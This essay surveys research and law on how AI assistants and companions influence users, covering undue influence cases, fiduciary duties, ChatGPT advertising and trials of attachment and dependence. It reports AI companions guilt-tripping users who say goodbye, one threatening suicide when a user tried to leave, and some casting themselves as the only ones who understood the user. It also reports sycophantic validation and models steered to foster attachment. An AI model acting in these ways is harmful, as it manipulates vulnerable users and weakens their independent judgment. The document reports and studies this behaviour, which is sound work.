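In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Roughly four in ten responses used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing the character physically holding the user back. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

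People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger at the attempt to keep them, not because they were enjoying themselves. The app's farewell messages gave them no good reason to stay, so the tactic is manipulation on most accounts, whether a programmer wrote it or a model learned it in training. It may also hurt the business, since it made people more inclined to give up the app.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Many of the companions acted as if they had needs that the user ought to meet. One woman kept swearing to her companion that she loved it, because it kept asking. When another participant wanted to end the relationship, her companion, which was playing a character with a mental illness, threatened to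 kill itself.

Chen and Hiniker also report that some companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user, though the example they give is milder. When a woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if others didn't understand. A good friend might say much the same once, but it is more worrying if a companion says it after every family argument, because the user may then stop explaining herself to her parents.

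A sample of 16 can't show how common this behaviour is. The researchers recruited some participants from among people who had posted online about their relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share. Some had also set up the fictional scenes in which the behaviour occurred.

### Whether this concerns general assistants

One could object that these are faults of companion apps, which earn money from attachment, and that people mostly confide in general-purpose assistants. This objection has some merit, because the audit of farewells covered only companion apps, and not all of the general models that Singh and colleagues tested encouraged a user's growing attachment.

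But a general-purpose assistant can also be a companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion by whether it provides companionship, whatever its designers intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users. In Chen and Hiniker's study, six of the 16 participants had formed their relationship with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

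One ChatGPT user, who was in a romantic relationship with the chatbot, mentioned being tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. The reply may have come from the romantic role the chatbot was playing, but the case shows that a general assistant can solicit care from a user when it takes on that role.

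Ruth has asked for help with paperwork and, later, for someone to talk to at night. She hasn't asked for a partner, and replies that pressure the user to keep talking are probably much rarer in conversations like hers. Researchers could check by giving several assistants four months of such messages, ending with one in which the user says she is going to call her sister instead, and recording whether the replies encourage her to call.

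## Undue influence and duties of loyalty

If Ruth trusted an assistant enough, a plain recommendation might change her mind about the loan, without any guilt, flattery or lies. English courts have dealt with this kind of power for more than two centuries. They call it undue influence, which is influence that arises from trust or dominance and displaces a person's free and independent judgment. The doctrine belongs to equity, the branch of English law that judges developed to give relief where the ordinary rules would allow an injustice. Judges have mostly applied it to gifts and contracts between people, but their reasoning helps explain how someone can willingly agree to something without having decided freely.

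### A gift to a sisterhood

In the early 1870s Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood and took vows of poverty and obedience. She gave several thousand pounds in cash and shares to its superior, Miss Skinner. The rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and some years later sued to recover her property.

The trial judge decided that she had been a free agent. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that, on the evidence, she was unusually intelligent, had taken good advice (though not from a lawyer) and had known exactly what she was doing.

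The Court of Appeal disagreed later that year, in *Allcard v Skinner*. Lord Justice Lindley found no pressure on Allcard beyond what came from her vows, training and own enthusiasm. But nobody independent had told her that the vows had no legal force, or that she would not get her property back if she left. The judges held that she could have reclaimed the gifts when she left the sisterhood. She still lost, because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long to sue.

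### What a court asks

The leading modern account of undue influence is Lord Nicholls's opinion in the House of Lords case *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which the other judges supported. The case combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts.

A person who alleges actual undue influence has to prove overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Without such proof, they can rely on presumed undue influence by showing that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for explanation because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. The court can then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence that the decision was made freely.

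Lord Nicholls declined to list every relationship that could qualify, and thought that dependence or vulnerability might qualify a relationship just as trust can. For a few relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client but not marriage, courts presume that one party has influence over the other without proof of trust.

A court should be suspicious only when a transaction calls for an explanation, because otherwise it would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The more a transaction disadvantages the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be. The doctrine of undue influence can cover a transaction that did the person no harm, though people seldom go to court over one.

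The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. This may not be enough, because someone can fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence.

### Influence without a trick

*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a Court of Appeal case, concerned Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, did his shopping, brought him meals and visited him in hospital. He raised the idea of giving her money several times over about a year, and she acted on it only when he told her from his hospital bed to cash in all his investments. They were worth £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and selling them created a tax liability of almost £50,000. She asked whether he was sure, but never told him the total.

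The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Mrs Osborn had put no pressure on him. The appeal judges still set it aside, because he had taken no advice from anyone and had never given the gift "full, free and informed thought". They did not regard Mrs Osborn's conduct as blameless, since she had lied to his family's solicitors about his papers after his death. But they held that the gift would have been set aside even if her conduct had been blameless.

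Mrs Osborn hadn't needed to manipulate Pritler, and an assistant that gave Ruth only honest reasons for the loan wouldn't be manipulating her either. Its influence could still be undue if she accepted those reasons because they came from the assistant. Stanley Strong similarly thought that counsellors persuade clients largely through the clients' trust in them. By contrast, a stranger who uses a false deadline to frighten someone into a purchase manipulates them without any relationship of trust.

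Judges have not settled whether the doctrine is mainly about the stronger party's misconduct or the weaker party's loss of independence. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means influence that someone has misused. In a later appeal, reported in Estates Gazette as *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the judges based their decision on public policy and not on any dishonest or wrongful act. The two positions are compatible in practice, since a court can presume misuse until the recipient disproves it. The difference matters more for AI, because a user who defers to a model can lose independence even if the model has no motives.

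### Ruth's loan

Suppose the assistant recommends the loan, gives honest reasons and never mentions Ruth's father. She lends her brother the whole $60,000, and his firm fails.

Ruth would have to prove that she trusted the assistant, because this isn't a relationship in which courts presume influence. She could point to four months of messages about her marriage, her panic attacks and her doubts about money, and to the times she followed its suggestions. The developer could answer that she also used it to look things up and often ignored it. The evidence would be better than usual, because there would be a word-for-word record of her conversations unless she had deleted it. In *Hammond*, the judges had to rely largely on what Mrs Osborn remembered of private conversations.

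The loan probably calls for explanation, because $60,000 is everything Ruth inherited and she may need it for housing within the year. People lend money to their brothers out of affection, and nobody would question a loan of $5,000. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts could usually be explained, because the business often supports them both, but Ruth gets no income from her brother's firm.

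The chat history might also contain evidence for the rebuttal. If the assistant had brought up her housing and urged her to talk to her divorce lawyer, and she had talked to the lawyer before paying, a court could well conclude that the decision was her own. If the assistant had instead offered to prepare the transfer that same night, it would be much harder to show that the decision was hers.

Ruth's case would most likely fail because the assistant had the influence but her brother got the loan. The presumption normally applies against someone who both had influence over a person and gained from it. Traditionally, a party to a contract is safe unless it knew that someone else had improperly influenced the other side. The House of Lords relaxed this knowledge requirement in claims against banks, since a bank can see that a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts. Ruth's brother may not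 know that she consulted an assistant. She could therefore fail to recover her money even if undue influence fairly describes what went wrong with her decision.

Now suppose the assistant recommends making the loan through a payment service that pays the assistant's developer 2% of each loan. The developer would earn $1,200 from Ruth's decision. The company that controls her trusted adviser would then profit from that adviser's recommendation, much as Mrs Osborn profited from Pritler's trust.

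A court would still have to treat trust in the assistant as trust in the company. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) note that judges have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI assistants pursue purposes defined by humans. The second point is a good reason to look past the software to the company that chose those purposes. The company would then need to show that Ruth decided freely, which would be hard if nobody had told her about the $1,200. Even so, her most realistic claim would be for the fee, and her brother would probably keep the loan on the agreed terms.

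### Motives, consent and advice

*Hammond* did not depend on a bad motive, so an assistant's lack of interests need not rule out a finding that it abused someone's trust, and its developer certainly has interests. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) reports that the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and propose judging them by objective standards instead of by a state of mind. The assistant's lack of interests is a serious difficulty only when nobody behind it gains anything, as in the first version of Ruth's loan.

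A developer could also say that Ruth agreed to its terms of service and chose to make the loan. Faced with a similar argument in 1807, Lord Eldon accepted that a donor had intended her gift, but said that what mattered was "how the intention was produced". Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to cultivate this kind of trust and then disclaim responsibility for it in standard terms.

Consent still matters. In *Allcard*, Lindley wrote that the doctrine exists to save people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly. If Ruth has weighed the risk for herself and still wants to help her brother, a court should not stop her.

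Consent is also difficult to protect. Since *Etridge*, banks have usually relied on a solicitor to confirm having explained the documents to the wife. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the case, the solicitor doesn't have to approve of the transaction or rule out undue influence. The wives' lawyers told the House of Lords that such advice was often perfunctory and that the system was a charade. *Box ticking justice* (2025) makes much the same criticism of how the system has worked since. A line under a chat window telling users to consult a professional is a weaker safeguard than even hurried advice from a solicitor.

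The most damaging objection is that advice isn't a transaction. A court can set aside a loan, but if the assistant's advice led Ruth to stop speaking to her brother, there would be no gift or contract to undo. Other laws don't reliably fill this gap. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes four scenarios, including a companion that gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views, and finds significant gaps in the legal protection against each.

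Outside a courtroom, though, one can ask whether a person made any given decision independently of a trusted adviser. Researchers have begun to look for signs of this in real conversations.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

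The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could rarely tell what a user's values were, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment. The table below gives their definitions.

| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Severe example | Most common form |
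|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion | Sycophantic validation of what the user already believes |
| Value-judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the assistant | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | Verdicts on someone's character, such as "toxic" |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | The user delegates many decisions across different parts of life | Complete scripts for messages |

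Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two types was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and roughly 300,000 with signs of a severely vulnerable user.

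Software development made up about 40% of the conversations behind these averages, and less than 1% of the software conversations had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who asks an assistant about their marriage is therefore much more likely than average to have a conversation with this potential.

In one group of conversations, people asked for help with romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. The assistant told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. The users sent the messages with few or no changes and immediately asked for the next one.

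Some people also treated the assistant's judgment as superior to their own, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection. Most of them cast it as an expert or mentor, but some addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The category is imprecise, since it also included users who had ordered the assistant to call them master. Conversations with more authority projection tended to show more signs of actual distortion. This may be because deference makes people easier to sway, or because people who already doubt their own judgment are more deferential.

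### Potential and actual harm

High potential for distortion doesn't mean anyone was harmed. As the researchers point out, a doctor has similar power over a patient, who depends on the doctor for treatment and an understanding of the illness. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote may also do so because it expresses exactly what they mean. People have long asked friends to help with difficult letters, and the study didn't compare what users did with what they would have done alone or with a friend's help.

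Sharma and colleagues looked for actual distortion by identifying users who had acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but detected no actual distortion of value judgments.

The cases of regret are the closest to displaced judgment. In one group of about 50, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it at once. They said things like "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition. Another group of about 50 had come to believe in conspiracies and other distorted versions of reality. Some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result, and most continued to hold these beliefs.

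The true rates could well be higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who regretted a message a week later would count only if they returned to the same conversation and told Claude. Some cases may also be errors, since a model rated the conversations and its summaries did not always match them.

The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For every kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that people had acted, or made moral judgments, against their own values, and those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings when they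 notice a harm, while some conversations with harms they don't notice are rated above average.

Such ratings need not directly shape a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the share of such replies much, which is better than following the raw ratings but does little to discourage the problem.

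The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### A duty owed by the developer

Undue influence gives Ruth a possible remedy after she has handed over the money. A fiduciary duty requires a party entrusted with another's interests to put those interests before its own. This duty would apply from the start and would also cover advice that never leads to a transaction.

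In 2016 Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". He reasoned that people give these companies information much as they give it to doctors and lawyers, on trust and without being able to check how they use it. He concluded that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique of treating technology companies as information fiduciaries in 2019. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that earns its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers can't easily be loyal to those people. They also feared that a reassuring legal label would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models. A statute could settle which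 duty came first, because directors have to pursue profits within the law, but companies would still have an incentive to hold people's attention.

Balkin's idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks this was because platforms such as social networks have no defined purpose, and their users do not delegate much to them or trust them in the relevant way. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that trust. On this view, a court should consider how a company markets and designs an assistant, how the assistant presents itself, and how people rely on it. The duty would be clearest for a product sold as a financial adviser, and more doubtful where users attribute to the system an authority it never claimed, as some who called Claude "Master" may have done.

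Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the fullest argument for applying fiduciary duties to AI assistants. Developers control an assistant's behaviour, memory and persona in ways users can't inspect or protect themselves against, and over months users come to rely on the developer's judgment. This doesn't by itself make developers fiduciaries, because employers have similar power over employees without being their fiduciaries. A relationship becomes fiduciary when one party undertakes to act in the other's interests and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking.

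According to Lange, developers give this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger if the product is meant for support or sensitive advice, invites deep disclosure and encourages long use. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant meets these conditions once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with a lot of personal context, as Ruth has.

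The developer would then owe users four duties. Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests, or an advertiser's, before the user's. Care requires competent decisions and enough monitoring to detect harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the product, and candour requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

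The weakest step in Lange's argument is the claim that the company has undertaken to put its users' interests before its own. A good shop assistant is attentive too, and nobody concludes that the shop has made its customers that promise. Lange could reply that shops don't invite customers to confide in them for months. That is a fair answer in Ruth's case, but it leaves open when a company begins to owe loyalty to an ordinary user of a search tool. The duty of care also has a drawback, which Lange acknowledges. A developer that watches for slow harm has to observe its users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

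Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that even if a tool can't owe anyone a duty, the companies behind it can. Erickson also argues that a loyal assistant need not be overbearing, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. For example, an assistant could warn someone about vaping and still answer their question.

A duty of loyalty would affect how companies train their models. Lange sees no conflict in training on signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first only a lapse in competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows where the ratings are wrong but doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. The thumbs-up data from Claude are a good example of such a fault, and publishing them makes it harder for any developer to claim it didn't know.

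Lange would require a developer whose interests conflict with the user's to remove the conflict if possible. Otherwise the developer must neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, or, if that fails, stop the conflicted activity. A breach doesn't require harm. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds.

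### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

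ChatGPT's ads were at first short texts in a section marked "sponsored" beneath the chat, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In October OpenAI announced a test of picture ads, which would initially appear while users were generating images. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its checks help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

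The conversation helps determine which ad appears. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns, and that the system then auctions the ad space. If Ruth were discussing her brother's failing firm, a business lender might be willing to pay a lot to appear beneath the answer.

An ad of that kind falls short of undue influence, because Ruth can see that it is an ad and it isn't the assistant's advice. The case would be very different if a lender could pay to appear in the answer without her knowledge, since she would then be trusting a paid recommendation. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion in intimate or emotional conversations, because people in them reasonably believe they are confiding in someone and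 not being sold something. Erickson would require an assistant that advises on small-business loans to disclose any funding from payday lenders.

Lange's duties are harder to satisfy. Keeping ads separate from answers removes the most obvious conflict of loyalty, provided the separation holds. But a company can show more ads to people who stay longer, so it has a reason to prefer answers that keep them talking, even if no advertiser influences the answers. Subscriptions create a milder version of the same conflict, since the company earns more if subscribers don't leave. Outsiders can't see whether either interest affects how OpenAI trains its models.

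The duty of care calls for measures like the check for vulnerable contexts, but the check poses a dilemma. Ruth's one-line question about the loan looks like ordinary business, and she wrote about her panic attacks in earlier messages, in February. A check that reads only the current conversation could easily let the ad through, while one that reads her memory profile would bring her most private disclosures into the advertising system.

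Candour would require telling Ruth that what she wrote had helped to select the ad, as well as labelling it "sponsored", because she might have written less had she known. Whether the ads breach the duty of good faith is less clear. Someone who began confiding in ChatGPT in January 2026 did so before it had any ads, and OpenAI changed the arrangement by introducing them later. OpenAI defends the ads on the ground that they help pay for the free version. This benefits people who can't afford a subscription, but they are also the ones who see the ads.

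Researchers could partly check OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence answers. They could give the same invented history to free and paid accounts, ask for advice on questions such as whether to take out a loan, and see whether the assistant recommended borrowing, or particular advertisers, more often to the free accounts. Matching answers would be good evidence that individual ads weren't affecting the advice. They wouldn't rule out an effect of advertising on training, because both kinds of account could be using a model that the company had already trained to keep people talking.

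## Reliance, attachment and dependence

People may keep returning to an assistant because it helps them, because they are fond of it, or because they find it hard to stop. A company's usage figures look much the same in each case. The difference for users is whether they could do without the assistant if it stopped being good for them.

### Four terms

Reliance means using a source of help regularly, which may be reasonable. Suppose a man with diabetes asks an assistant every Sunday to plan his meals for the week. If the service is down, he uses a cookbook instead and isn't bothered. He relies on the assistant, but he isn't attached to it, dependent on it or addicted to it.

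Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person turns to someone or something for comfort and dislikes being separated from them or it. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) describes a person's bond with an AI as one-way because the AI does not return it. For example, a widower who talked to a chatbot every night after his wife died may now write to it only on his wedding anniversary. He no longer relies on it, but he would be sad if the company deleted it, so he is still attached to it.

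Dependence is reliance that continues when it no longer benefits the person, or that is distressing to give up. An office worker might have an AI assistant check every email, even though the checks now take longer than the writing and change almost nothing. She gets anxious if she sends an email unchecked. She has no affection for the assistant and would happily switch to another, so this is dependence without attachment. The definition also covers some reliance that is good for people, such as a patient's reliance on a good doctor, because losing the doctor would be distressing.

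Addiction requires loss of control and serious harm, but it can occur without attachment or reliance. For example, a student might play out adventure stories with a chatbot until four every morning, have failed a year of university, and have deleted the app six times. He invents new characters every night and isn't attached to any of them. He isn't relying on the chatbot either, because he never went to it for help. Many people addicted to a chatbot would probably also be dependent on it, though.

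The amount of use is a poor guide to which term applies. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance, or a central role in managing emotions. Ruth, who writes to her assistant late at night, relies on it if it helps her through the divorce and she could stop without much trouble. She has become dependent if she is still writing every night in October and feels no better for it.

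### Liking and wanting

In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that addiction research should separate the pleasure people get from something ("liking") from the drive to seek it out ("wanting"). The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A heavy smoker may crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys, and many people pick up their phones without expecting to find anything interesting.

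If the same thing happened with an assistant, a user would want to talk to it more and more while enjoying the conversations less. Researchers can't see this pattern in a single conversation, so they have to follow the same people over time.

### A month of conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, randomly assigned the model's manner, the kind of topic, and whether the model had a memory.

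They varied the manner by making the model more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides more as time goes on, and acts as if it is invested in the user. The researchers trained a steering vector, *v*, which is a direction in the model's activations that produces this behaviour, and added it to the activations *h* in one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

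*h* ← *h* + *λv*

*λ* (lambda) sets the dose. Participants received one of five doses, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it the most relationship-seeking. At 0 the model behaved as usual. Written instructions can produce similar behaviour, but a user can undo them by asking the model to talk like a close friend. The vector's effect was much harder to undo with such requests.

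Half of the participants chose from a menu of personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated British policy proposals with the model, which argued in favour of each one. For half of each group, the model received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the rest, it had no information from previous days.

Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

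The table below shows the main differences over the month. All figures are points on a 0–100 scale except the last row, which is in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | no significant difference |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference | −4.3 |
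| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | no significant difference | −0.06 |

Emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did, and the gap between the topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The reliance score combines two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. Part of the gap may come from this wording, since someone who has spent the week discussing a job offer has more advice to act on than someone who has debated taxes. It is harder to dismiss the finding that people with emotional topics relied on the model more even though they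 found it less helpful.

The difference in emotional health was very small. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.06 standard deviations would put the average person in the emotional group at about the 48th percentile of the political group. The emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, while those who debated policy were slightly better off (by about 0.09 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

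In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. A company that collected ratings only after the first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy such a model later. Relationship-seeking models also had an early benefit for people's mood after each conversation, but this benefit faded over the month.

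A moderate dose (*λ* = 0.5) produced the most attachment, and the highest dose seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.3, not far below the dose with the most attachment.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants received. A model that encourages attachment in this way may therefore give worse advice to people who become attached to it.

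### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over. Relationship-seeking models raised separation distress by 6 points. It increased over the month with every model, while the feeling of being understood declined.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could leave immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent stayed. Some of them were probably being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once.

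Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each person's liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%, while 14% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

The 23% figure counts participants by the direction of each trend, however small the change, so it does not estimate how many people became dependent. Separation distress also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The group could therefore include someone who had grown a little bored with the AI but was a little sorry to see the study end.

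It is more informative to compare how often the pattern occurred in the randomly assigned groups. Kirk and colleagues did so using a figure from medicine called the "number needed to harm", the number of people who have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was the same for emotional topics compared with political ones. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, about one more in every 11 showed the pattern than among people who had neither, a difference of about 9 points. These figures cover only the pattern itself, and nobody knows how often it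 leads to lasting dependence.

### Why memory made so little difference

Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. Participants did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had a memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory also shifted people's view of the AI slightly from tool towards friend (by 3 points), but a relationship-seeking manner shifted it far more (by 14.5 points).

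A warm manner may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with relationship-seeking models rated how much it remembered 13 points higher than the others did. The five-day Google DeepMind trial similarly found that people felt no closer to a model with memory or a profile than to one without.

On this evidence, what people discuss with an assistant and how it talks to them affect attachment more than the facts it has stored about them, so turning memory off might do little to help someone who worries about becoming too reliant. But participants talked with the assistant for less than four hours over the month, and most had no particular need to confide. After years of confiding, a person might find it much harder to leave an assistant that had stored their history, if only because they would have to explain everything again to another one.

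The result also concerns attachment, not the quality of advice. A memory profile can make some models much more sycophantic without making users fonder of them. Participants in the trial also did persuasion tasks, such as discussing whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish the results of those tasks separately, which could show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

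### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, described in Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

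The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported in March 2025 that voice and topic made a difference. The revised analysis supersedes those results, though people still repeat them.

This doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' findings on emotional topics. Each type of conversation had only about 330 participants, far too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The trials also measured different things. Wanting to discuss a problem with an AI, or acting on its advice, is reliance, and people can rely more on something without becoming emotionally dependent on it.

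Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. As with the Character.AI survey, heavy use could cause loneliness or result from it, or something else could cause both.

Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. She is lonelier, has her evenings free and talks to the chatbot for an hour a night. She finishes the month as a lonely heavy user, even if the conversations helped her. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't account for the break-up's effect, because it came later.

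Other studies don't settle which explanation is right. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis that found links in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use.

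Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a month with one is better or worse than a month without. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about light use, but ten minutes a day is far less than the hours some people spend with a companion.

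### Teenagers and companion users

In trials, participants use a chatbot because researchers ask them to. Researchers studying people who sought one out have mostly relied on what users post online or choose to share.

Surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts described using chatbots for comfort, to explore identity and to rehearse difficult conversations, but also described chatbots replacing friends and disrupting schoolwork. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not stop users from feeling guilt, obligation or grief.

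These posts can't show how common such problems are among teenagers, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, overuse and distress, and prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping when extracting quotations. They also had a model infer each writer's age from clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, its classifications were about 91% accurate, but nobody could verify the writers' ages.

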